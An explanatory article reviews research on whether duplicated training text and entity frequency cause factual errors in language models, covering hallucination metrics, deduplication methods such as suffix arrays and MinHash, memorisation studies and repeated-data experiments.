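# Training-data duplication and entity frequency as causes of factual errors in language models

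## What counts as a factual error, a duplicate and a frequent entity?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and they sometimes state things that are false. A model that reliably gives Shakespeare's birthplace will often get a minor poet's wrong. Researchers have looked for causes in the training text. One possible cause is duplication, which is common because websites copy passages from one another. Another is entity frequency, which is how often the text mentions a particular person, place, work or other named thing. Some entities appear millions of times and others hardly at all. Duplication and frequency are easy to confuse because every copy of a page about a poet also adds mentions of the poet.

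### How facts end up in a model

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next ("Paris") gets a slightly higher probability in that position. It repeats this for every token in the training text. Much of that text is hard to predict without facts, so the adjustments that improve prediction also store facts.

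Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained twelve small models this way, using only English Wikipedia. The models had not been trained to answer questions, so the team rewrote quiz questions as unfinished sentences. For example, "What TV network does Funny or Die Presents air on?" became a statement that stops just before the answer, and the team counted the model as correct if it continued with the right name.

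Next-token training does not separately check whether the text is true. If the text gives the wrong town, training makes that town more probable. A model also always has a most probable continuation, even when the training text never contained the answer. It produces "I don't know" only if training has made those tokens more probable than a guess.

### Correct, wrong and abstained

A factual error is any false statement of fact that a model makes, whether in answer to a question or in free text. A model can also abstain from a question by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made these distinctions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct.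 An answer that names Weghorst but hesitantly adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because it contradicts the correct answer even though it is hedged. An answer that only advises the user to look it up counts as not attempted.

Accuracy alone hides the difference between a wrong answer and no answer. Suppose three invented models each face 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Wrong, as share of answers given | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
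|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 20% | 17% |
| Model C | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 45% | 100% |

A and B have the same accuracy, but A makes six times as many false statements. C is the most accurate of the three but still makes more than four times as many as B. Real models can also have similar accuracy and different error rates. On a small set of about a hundred niche questions, the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found Claude Sonnet 4 correct on 68.6% and wrong on 16.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 was correct on 67.9% and wrong on the other 32.1%, because it never abstained.

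The last two columns of the table matter because researchers have used the name "hallucination rate" for both. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, divide wrong answers by all questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly correct + wrong + abstained)

By that measure Grok 4 scored 64% and GPT-5 scored 81%, although both had an accuracy of 39%. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by the number of answers given. On its short questions, GPT-4o had a rate of 45% and Llama 3.1 405B a rate of 27%. Recalculated with Jackson and colleagues' formula, the same results come to about 91% and 17%, because GPT-4o abstained on only 4% of the questions and the Llama model on 57%. Both formulas are valid, but their results are not comparable, because the *HalluLens* formula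 measures how often a model's answers are wrong, while Jackson and colleagues' measures how often a model that lacks the right answer answers wrongly instead of abstaining.

The distinction between accuracy and hallucination rate still matters for newer models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised version of the Omniscience test, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

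"Hallucination" has competing definitions. The common one, which fits questions about factual error, is a false statement that the model presents as true. Bang and colleagues instead judge the output against the model's training data or the text it was given. In their example, a model whose training data ends in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. After the Paris games that answer is a factual error, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Newer data would correct the Tokyo answer, while a model that invents details about a nonexistent bookshop should learn to abstain. Their definition also excludes falsehoods repeated throughout the training data, which makes it awkward for studying whether repetition causes errors.

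A recall error is a factual error on a question whose answer the model should have learned in training. It is hard to establish what a model should have learned. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that nobody has generally shown that the questions in popular tests are answerable from a model's training data. Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, assume that every large model has trained on Wikipedia, so they ask only about facts whose subject has a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. One of their questions asks in what city and state Dan Wickline was born (Norwalk, California). The assumption is reasonable, but it guarantees only that the answer appeared in the training data at least once.

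### Answering a question and writing freely

An error rate means something different in free generation than in question answering, because the model's own output, rather than an examiner, determines the subject. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on 10,000 statements about films (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year), had each one generate 10,000 statements, and measured the share that were false. The models were not asked questions and could not abstain. A model that repeated one true statement 10,000 times would score perfectly on this measure but fail nearly every question in a quiz about the same films.

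Most real use falls somewhere in between, with a user naming a topic and the model writing several paragraphs about it. Bang and colleagues split such texts into single claims and checked each against Wikipedia, which supported on average 71% of GPT-4o's claims (an unsupported claim may still be true). Models also abstain less when they write at length. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the short questions and 23% of the long-form prompts. Part of that gap arises because the team kept the most obscure topics out of the long-form prompts. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short questions predicts accuracy in long texts, so a finding about recall errors may not apply to false statements in an essay.

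### One birthplace, four kinds of repetition

Suppose an obscure poet named Mira Tollan was born in a town called Askevik, both invented for this example. Her birthplace could relate to the training data in at least four ways.

A news agency might publish a short notice containing the sentence "Mira Tollan was born in Askevik". If 500 sites reprint the notice word for word, the copies are exact duplicates. If each site changes the headline or a few words, the copies are near-duplicates, which are documents that differ by only a few words or lines. If ten writers each report the fact in their own words, for example in an obituary, a local history or a review, their sentences are paraphrases. Finally, 500 festival programmes might list Tollan's name while no document gives her birthplace.

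Deduplication is the removal of exact or near-duplicates from the data before training. Its effect on Tollan depends entirely on which of these situations holds:

| In the training data | Mentions of Tollan | Documents that give her birthplace | Documents left after deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice, copied word for word | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| One notice, copied with small changes | 500 | 500 | about 1, or up to 500 if the filter catches only exact copies |
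| Ten independent wordings | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Name only, in 500 different programmes | 500 | 0 | 500, none with the birthplace |

(Filters differ in how they find copies. One that compares whole documents will miss a shared sentence inside otherwise different pages.)

All four situations raise Tollan's entity frequency, and three of them raise it by the same amount. A researcher who only counted her name in the raw data could not tell the reprinted notice from the festival programmes, even though only the notice could teach a model where she came from. The co-occurrence count is more informative. It is the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a question, here "Tollan" and "Askevik". Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages containing both subject and answer tracked their largest model's accuracy better than the number of mentions of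 the subject alone or the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. They saw the same pattern in three models that other groups had trained on broader data.

The programmes also show why it is useful to separate recall errors from other factual errors. If a model trained on them gives Oslo as Tollan's birthplace, it has made a factual error but not a recall error, because the correct birthplace was not in its training data.

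Developers often train a model on the same data more than once, which repeats facts even when the data contains no copies. An exposure is one occasion in training on which the model processes a given fact, in any wording. Gottesman and colleagues gave some of their models six passes over Wikipedia, so a sentence that occurs once in the data produces six exposures, even after deduplication.

### Why most entities are rare

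Mentions follow a heavily lopsided pattern. Its idealised form is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Zipf: rank things from most to least frequent, and frequency multiplied by rank stays roughly constant. Suppose a collection of text mentions a million entities, and the top one has a million mentions. The law then predicts:

| Rank | Mentions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
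| 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

The thousand most frequent entities, 0.1% of the total, account for about half of all mentions. Nine in ten entities have ten mentions or fewer. This follows from the constant product, since ten times as many entities meet a mention threshold when it is divided by ten. Researchers call these rarely mentioned entities the long tail.

Real collections follow the same pattern less neatly. In Gottesman and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia, about 4.3 million entities receive at least one hyperlink from an article. Roughly three quarters receive ten or fewer, and only 13,000, or 0.3%, receive more than a thousand. Wikipedia's editors normally link only the first mention in an article, so true mention counts are higher. The imbalance appears even among countries. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues,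 2026) reports 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish their data. Luxembourg is rare only compared with other countries, since a poet like Tollan might have a dozen mentions.

Mentions of an entity are hard to count. "Buffalo" may be a city, a football team or an animal, and most mentions of Tollan in a text about her will be "she". Gottesman and colleagues tested a search that ignored capitalization and accepted every listed alias of an entity. At the greatest search depth they tried, only 27% of the passages it returned were about the entity. Outsiders cannot count mentions at all for most commercial models, because the developers keep the training data private.

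Many studies therefore use a stand-in for mention counts. Yuan and colleagues, for example, sort entities by the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared page visits with mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens of a later OLMo model's training data. Across 2,000 entities the two rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation fell to 0.10 among the rarest entities and 0.41 among the most frequent, partly because any correlation shrinks within a narrow range. Page visits still seem good enough to tell London from a village, but close to useless for ranking villages. Counts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, do worse overall. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29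 between them and counts in real training text. When researchers call an entity "long-tail", it therefore matters whether they counted its mentions or estimated them from popularity.

### The puzzle

Deduplication can reduce the number of documents that give Tollan's birthplace from 500 to one, making it one of the rarest facts in the training data. If models recall facts better the more often they appear in that data, deduplication should make this one harder to recall. Evidence that models do better on frequent facts is easy to find. Gottesman and colleagues' models correctly answered 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, and 7.4% of a full question set dominated by rare facts.

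People who assemble training data routinely delete duplicates. The usual argument is that a model trained on repeated text learns to recite passages instead of learning from varied ones, and that it has 500 chances to learn a false sentence that appears on 500 sites. Miao and Kearns argue against always removing duplicates. In their experiments, deliberately repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%.

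These positions conflict only if a copy has the same effect on a model as an independent mention. A model trained on five hundred copies of one notice might learn where Mira Tollan was born, or it might learn a sentence that it can complete only when a question uses the same words.

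## What does deduplication change in a trained model?

Researchers can test how duplicates affect a model by deleting them from the training data, training the model again and comparing the results. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment on which much later work relies. The team worked mainly with C4, a collection of about 360 million web pages. Comparing every pair of pages would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons, so they built two faster programs, one to find passages that recur across otherwise different pages and another to find whole pages that are nearly the same.

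### Finding repeated passages with a suffix array

The passage-finding program looks for any string of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. It joins all the documents into one long sequence and takes every suffix of that sequence, meaning the text from some position to the end. It then sorts the suffixes alphabetically. The list of their starting positions, in sorted order, is a suffix array. For the word "banana" it looks like this:

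| Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

Sorting the suffixes puts repeats side by side. In "banana", for example, the two suffixes that begin with "ana" are neighbours in the table. The program therefore only has to compare the start of each suffix with the start of the next to find long repeats. When two documents shared a passage of 50 tokens or more, Lee and colleagues deleted the passage from one document and kept the rest of that document.

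Matches of under ten tokens are common in ordinary English. The researchers inspected 25-token matches by hand and found no accidental ones, but they cautiously doubled that length and set the threshold at 50 tokens. As a result, the filter does not remove a lone sentence such as "Mira Tollan was born in Askevik" if the text around it differs from page to page, though it would delete the sentence along with the rest of a reprinted notice.

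### Finding near-duplicate documents with MinHash

The program for whole documents uses MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997. It treats a document as a set of overlapping five-word runs. The similarity of two documents is their Jaccard index, J, which is the number of runs that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either. Replacing one word in the middle of a 200-word notice changes five of its 196 runs, so the two versions share 191 runs out of 201 and J is 0.95. Ten replacements, spaced well apart, reduce J to 0.59, although 95% of the words are the same.

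Calculating J for every pair of documents would be too slow, so MinHash estimates it from fingerprints. A hash function turns each run into a random-looking number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J, because every run in the combined set is equally likely to produce the minimum, and the two numbers match only if that run is in both documents. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions and split the resulting numbers into 450 groups of 20. Two documents became candidate duplicates if all 20 numbers matched in at least one group.

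All 20 numbers in a given group agree with probability J^20. The chance that no group agrees is (1 − J^20)^450, which gives:

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − J^20)^450

| Similarity J | J^20 | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00004 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.0115 | 99.5% |

So the formula's result changes sharply somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8. The team then calculated the true J of each candidate pair and required both J and edit similarity to exceed 0.8. An edit similarity above 0.8 roughly means that changing fewer than a fifth of one document's tokens would turn it into the other.

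This filter would miss the notice with ten replaced words. The 50-token filter would probably miss it too, because the replacements break the notice into short pieces. Neither method removes paraphrases. Ten obituaries of Tollan in ten writers' own words would certainly remain, since they would share hardly any five-word runs.

### What the filters caught

Lee and colleagues ran both programs on four English datasets, three of which already had some protection against duplicates or came from edited sources.

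| Dataset | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens inside a repeated 50-token string |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word (single news sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

One 61-word sentence of filler about wedding designs occurs 61,036 times in C4's training portion. Many near-duplicates in the news datasets are agency stories that several sites published with slightly different formatting, much like the notice about Tollan.

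Deduplicating computer-generated pages can remove facts. Two pages in C4 advertise flights with the airline Condor in identical words, except for the airports, the dates and the number of flights a week (about six on one page, about seven on the other). A filter that keeps only one page discards the details found only on the other. Losing an old flight advertisement matters little, but the duplicates in Wikipedia included automatically generated pages about the results of sports games. Lee and colleagues did not study what kind of information their filters removed.

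### Less copying, and about the same perplexity

The team then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version, for about two passes over the data. Each model wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as memorised if it belonged to a 50-token string that occurs word for word in the training data. After one pass, 1.926% of tokens were memorised for the model trained on the original data, 0.189% for the one trained with near-duplicates removed and 0.138% for the one trained with repeated passages removed. After two passes the gap was smaller, but the models trained on deduplicated data still copied about a sixth (0.264%) and a ninth (0.168%) as much as the model trained on the original data (1.571%).

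Their other measure was perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token))

On text with no copy in the training data, the three models did about equally well. The model trained without repeated passages was almost 3 points better on Wikipedia text. As expected, it did worse on pages with duplicates in the original C4, because the model trained on the original data had seen those pages more often.

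In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the same three models a more demanding test. They prompted each model with the beginning of a passage from C4 and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. For passages repeated fewer than 35 times in C4, the model trained without repeated passages reproduced 1.2%, and the model trained on the original data reproduced 3.6%. Deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect that the filters missed some variants of heavily copied text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even carefully deduplicated collections contain near-duplicates and reworded templates.

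None of these numbers depends on whether a statement is true. A model is counted as copying when it reproduces a correct encyclopedia entry, but not when it invents a birthplace in new wording. Carlini and colleagues illustrate their definition of memorisation with a model that completes "My phone number is" with the number from its training data, an answer that would count as correct in a test of factual accuracy.

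One of their samples suggests that memorising can prevent errors. The prompt was a list of quotations that broke off at "A new idea is first". A 6-billion-parameter model had memorised the list and credited the line to William James, as the training text did. A smaller model ended the sentence differently and credited George Bernard Shaw, and a still smaller one credited Thomas Paine. This is only one example, and the training text may itself be wrong about James.

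Perplexity is no better as a guide to truth, because it averages over every token. Suppose one token in a 200-token notice determines which town is named, and a model's probability for the correct token falls from 50% to 0.5%. The model has in effect lost the fact, but its perplexity on the notice rises by only 2.3%, say from 20 to 20.5. Lee and colleagues saw perplexity differences of about one point between smaller models that differed only in their random starting values, so a rise of half a point would be indistinguishable from that random variation.

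They wrote that they had not investigated the negative consequences of deduplication. They named closed-book question answering, in which a model must answer without consulting any documents, as a task that requires memorisation.

### How surveys arrived at "duplication bias"

A year later Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, listed unfiltered duplicates among the ways data leads to hallucination. For this they cited only Lee and colleagues, correctly reporting their finding that duplicates make a model more likely to repeat memorised phrases. Ji and colleagues were writing largely about systems that summarise, translate or describe a given source, and they defined hallucination as output that is unfaithful to that source. If a summariser adds a memorised phrase that the article does not contain, it has hallucinated in their sense even if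 the phrase is true. This definition made it fairly easy for them to connect copying with hallucination, although they had no measurement of the connection.

Later surveys applied the idea to chatbots that answer questions from memory, where hallucination usually means a false statement. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) divides the dataset problems behind hallucination into missing data and repeated data. For repetition, it cites evidence of a drop in general performance. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) named the idea "duplication bias". It argues that duplicates push a model from generalising towards memorising, and that the model then favours duplicated text over the content the user wanted.

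Huang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the training data repeatedly lists red apples, watermelon, cherries and strawberries as the most common red fruits. When a user asks for red fruits other than apples, the model recites the whole list. This isn't a factual error in the ordinary sense, since the model has ignored an instruction without saying anything false about apples.

*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) went further and called duplicates a "key" source of hallucination, in wording close to Lee and colleagues' abstract. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) credits Lee's team with showing that deduplication reduces memorisation, reduces overlap between training and test data, and makes training more efficient, but does not claim that it improves factual accuracy.

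The evidence that these surveys cite shows that duplicates cause models to copy training text. It does not show that duplicates cause models to state falsehoods, because none of the cited experiments tested whether copied text is false more often than what the model would otherwise have written. That claim may still be true. But Huang and colleagues also attribute hallucination to facts that are rare in the training data, and removing copies makes some facts rarer. The repetition experiments of Miao and Kearns are also evidence against the claim.

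### Do deduplicated models answer more factual questions?

Developers still use the same two methods. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models, its developers removed exact copies of documents, then near-duplicates with MinHash (24% of the remaining documents), and then repeated passages with suffix arrays. They split the collection into 56 parts for the suffix-array search because one array for a whole web collection would be unwieldy.

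Sharding can have an odd effect on widely copied facts. Suppose that the filter deletes a passage wherever it finds two or more copies in one shard, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, assume in their analysis. If C copies fall at random into N shards, the expected number of survivors is:

survivors = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

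With 50 shards, a passage with two copies keeps 1.96 of them on average, and a passage with 500 copies keeps 0.02. The most widely reprinted notice would usually disappear from the training data. Sharding also leaves many near-duplicates in place. *DataComp-LM* (2024) examined a web collection that its makers had deduplicated in 16 shards, and found that deduplicating the whole collection at once would have removed another 45% of the documents.

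Most comparisons of deduplicated and undeduplicated web text cannot show how deduplication affects factual recall. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found that weaker MinHash settings made models worse, but it tested deduplication on tasks such as finishing a passage or choosing a sensible ending. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained two models on 350 billion tokens each, one with repeated passages and one without, and compared their average scores over eight tasks. *DataComp-LM* also relies on an aggregate score.

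Even by such averages, more deduplication is not always better. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing near-duplicates separately within each web crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens. The researchers then tried several ways of removing duplicates across crawls, one of which cut the data to 4.4 trillion tokens, but none improved the models. *LLM360 K2* (2025) interprets these results as a sign that copies carry information, since people repost articles they think well of. *FineWeb2* (2025) offers some support from other languages. In some of them deduplication helped little, but models improved when the researchers repeated documents according to how many duplicates each originally had.

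*Primus* (2025) comes closer to measuring factual knowledge. Its developers deduplicated 1.21 billion tokens of cybersecurity text, leaving 0.23 billion. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B further on the deduplicated text and another on an equally large random sample of the original. The model trained on deduplicated text did clearly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. However, because the two training sets had the same number of tokens, the deduplicated one also contained far more distinct documents. The gain may have come from those additional documents, and the duplicates themselves may have done no harm. Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence of how often a model makes false statements, because the model only has to pick from the options.

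Of these comparisons, only Wang and colleagues' experiment at Tencent reports separate scores for closed-book factual questions. They trained 30-billion-parameter models for 295 billion tokens each on versions of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Two of their tests were Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Deduplication | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average of eight tests |
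|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.87% | 78.75% | 51.89% |
| MinHash | 27.65% | 77.92% | 51.51% |
| MinHash, then suffix array | 28.67% | 78.06% | 52.79% |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated chunk | 24.32% | 77.36% | 52.14% |
| MinHash, then an adaptive number of copies | 28.14% | 78.89% | 52.90% |

Lee and colleagues' two methods together raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 2.8 points and lowered it on TriviaQA by 0.7. The most aggressive filter split pages into chunks of roughly a line or a sentence and kept one copy of each. It gave the worst result on both factual tests, worse even than no deduplication, although its average over all eight tests was higher than without deduplication.

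The adaptive filter uses the same chunks, but the number of copies it keeps depends on how many there are and how long the chunk is. It would keep about eight copies of a short sentence that appears ten times, but only one copy if the sentence appears 500 times. Wang and colleagues chose this rule after inspecting samples. Chunks with very many copies were mostly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while chunks with a few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. This filter beat the one-copy rule by 3.8 and 1.5 points on the two factual tests. That result is the best evidence so far that a modest number of copies helps a model recall facts, though the researchers report no repeat runs, and gaps of a point or so may be chance.

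A mixed result makes sense because deduplication with a fixed training budget reduces exposures to copied facts and increases exposures to uncopied ones. A run of 295 billion tokens covers 4.7% of the original 6.28 trillion tokens, but 29% of the 1.01 trillion that remain after MinHash. If training samples pages at random, a notice with 500 copies gets about 23 exposures on average before deduplication and 0.3 afterwards. A page with only one copy goes from 0.05 exposures to 0.3. The effect on a test therefore depends on whether it covers copied or uncopied facts.

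These scores measure accuracy, and Wang and colleagues do not separate wrong answers from abstentions. No published comparison described here reports how often models trained with and without deduplication state falsehoods.

### How copies could lead to false statements

The simplest way duplication could cause factual errors is that many pages copy the same falsehood. Huang and colleagues give the example of Thomas Edison, whom people often call the inventor of the light bulb although he improved on earlier designs. Models do repeat such misconceptions. TruthfulQA tests them with 817 questions about common false beliefs, 437 of which were selected by discarding questions that GPT-3 answered correctly. But TruthfulQA does not show how often each misconception appeared in a model's training data, or whether the model learned it from copied text or from people who independently believed it.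 Deduplication would help only with copies, and thousands of writers have credited Edison with the invention in their own words.

Deduplication could also make this problem worse. If 500 sites reprint a notice that correctly gives Tollan's birthplace as Askevik and one blog gives it as Oslo, the training data contains 500 copies of the true statement and one of the false one. After deduplication, it contains one of each. None of the experiments above tested either effect by varying the number of copies of a true and a false statement.

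A model may also start on a memorised passage and continue it where it does not belong, as in the fruit example. A model that had memorised one Condor advertisement might give that page's number of weekly flights for a different route. Researchers have tested whether models reproduce memorised passages, but not whether they do so in the wrong context. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model trained on the original C4 with the first 32 tokens of duplicated pages, it reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The memorised text was the right continuation because the prompt came from the same page.

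Carlini and colleagues' results give some reason to think that memorized text intrudes less often into other contexts. Their 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of the original text and 65% when given 450, so recitation depends heavily on how much of the source is in the prompt. A user's question usually contains very little of it. But a short stock phrase may need less of a cue than the 50 tokens used in these tests, and nobody in this line of work has counted how often such a phrase appears in the wrong place and makes a statement false.

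Removing text can also introduce errors. Lee and colleagues point out that many documents repeat the same attribution, so a filter might delete the attribution and leave the content, and a model would then learn a quotation without its author. They did not test whether this happens, or whether models lose facts that appear only in discarded near-duplicates.

Finally, copies may do harm indirectly. Each copy takes up training time that could have gone to new text, and memorising it may use capacity that would otherwise have stored something else. Researchers have tested this by repeating chosen parts of the training data and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text it has not seen.

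## How much does repeated text damage a model?

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In a typical run, 90 billion of those tokens appeared once, and the other 10 billion came from a small sample repeated many times. They then measured the model's loss on new text that contained none of the repeated sample. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

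For a model with 800 million parameters, the damage was greatest when the sample was 100 million tokens (0.1% of the total) and the model saw it about 100 times. The model then predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size. Leaving out the 10 billion repeated tokens would have done much less harm.

### Damage to copying

Repetition hurt the models' ability to copy earlier text far more than the average loss suggests. To test copying, the team gave the models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. A model can predict the later copies by looking back at the earlier ones, even if it has never seen the book. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most damaging repeat count, several models copied only as well as models a third of their size, but on ordinary new text they did as well as models at most 15% smaller.

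The researchers looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current prediction. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. If an obituary begins with "Mira Tollan", an induction head would raise the probability of "Tollan" after a later "Mira". The researchers tested for this behavior with repeated sequences of random tokens. With 3% repeated data, the heads on average matched earlier occurrences only as well as those of models about a third smaller. Weaker induction heads may therefore explain the worse copying, but the test shows only that the two got worse together. The researchers also tried to trace the failure inside a two-layer model and found no clear explanation.

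They also compared two very small, one-layer models on the name "Potters", which the models process as two pieces, "Pot" and "ters". The last three times the name appears in the paragraph, the model trained without repeats gave "ters" a probability above 97%, while the model trained with repeats gave it less than 4%. A larger model with the same defect might get a name wrong even when it is in the user's prompt. That would be a factual error but not a recall error, because the model would not need to remember anything from training.

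### The same number of tokens, repeated differently

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the small models had far more text per parameter than the large ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, by Jessica Chudnovsky, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, reports a newer version of the experiment in which the amount of text grows with the model. The team trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages, with 20 tokens per parameter as the standard amount. Repeats always made up 10% of the tokens, but the number of times each repeated page appeared varied.

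For the largest model, the standard amount is 6.88 billion tokens, of which 688 million are repeats. The same 688 million tokens can come from very different pools of text (the page counts assume 1,000 tokens per page):

| Times the model sees each page | Size of the repeated pool | Pages in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 million tokens | 69,000 |
| 155 | 4.4 million tokens | 4,400 |
| 10,000 | 69,000 tokens | 69 |

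The damage for this model peaked near 155 repeats. The team tested 25 combinations of model size and training length, and an intermediate repeat count did the most damage in each. At the worst count for each combination, loss on held-out text (pages kept out of the training data) was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats, with a median of 3.1%.

A 3% rise in loss sounds small, so the researchers converted it into wasted computing power. They trained six models of different sizes without repeats and fitted a curve to their losses:

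L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For any model trained with repeats, the curve gives the amount of computation, C*, that would have produced the same loss without repeats. The compute-equivalent loss is the share that was wasted:

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C* / C

Training the largest model takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, for which the curve predicts a loss of 2.93. At the worst repeat count, the model's loss was about 3.01, which the curve predicts for only 67% of that computation. Its compute-equivalent loss was 0.33, compared with 0.19 for the smallest model. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, one would expect both figures to be about 0.1, since those tokens made up a tenth of the training.

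The 0.33 is a rough estimate because it depends on a three-parameter curve fitted to six runs, and the team trained each combination only once. They consider the peak at an intermediate repeat count more reliable.

The number of repeats that did the most damage also fell as models grew. The 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens. Across the sizes tested, the most damaging number of repeats was almost inversely proportional to the number of parameters. Extending that trend gives about seven repeats for a model with 8 billion parameters and one repeat at around 60 billion, where the formula stops making sense. Chudnovsky and colleagues do not treat the trend as an exact prediction for large models.

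### Why an intermediate repeat count is worst

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising repeated text can lower a model's training loss even while the model gets worse at everything else. In their rough numbers, an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 and a 400-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.2. Text that a model has fully memorised has a loss of 0. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data, and this takes up so much capacity that it predicts the other nine tenths like the smaller model. Its average loss is then:

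0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours the change.

Repeated text may do the most damage when the model can memorise it, but only by using much of its capacity. A pool of 69,000 pages seen 10 times each is too large and appears too rarely to memorise, while a pool of 69 pages seen 10,000 times is easy to memorise but takes up little capacity. Pools between these extremes can appear often enough to memorise and still be large enough to use much of the model's capacity. Hernandez and colleagues found some support for this explanation: the damage peaked at about the repeat count where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. They did not measure how much capacity the memorised text occupied, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

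Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs and has no attention heads. Their regression can use only some of the inputs that determine the right answer, so the missing inputs act like random errors in the examples. Errors in independent examples partly cancel out, but copies of one example all have the same error, so their errors add up. With r copies, their contribution to the variance grows with r² instead of r. When there are only a few distinct repeated examples, the regression can fit them closely and still fit the rest. A larger set of repeated examples distorts more of the fit. This suggests that the peak does not depend on anything specific to language models, although it does not establish that the same mechanism operates in them.

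### Repeating the whole collection

Repeating all of the data a few times is much less harmful. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion tokens once and another for four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They also found no significant drop in average scores on 19 language tasks for 4.2-billion-parameter models trained for up to about four passes.

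They summarised their results by estimating how much new text the repeated text is worth:

effective data = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

U is the amount of distinct text and R is the number of passes after the first. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, sixteen are worth 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

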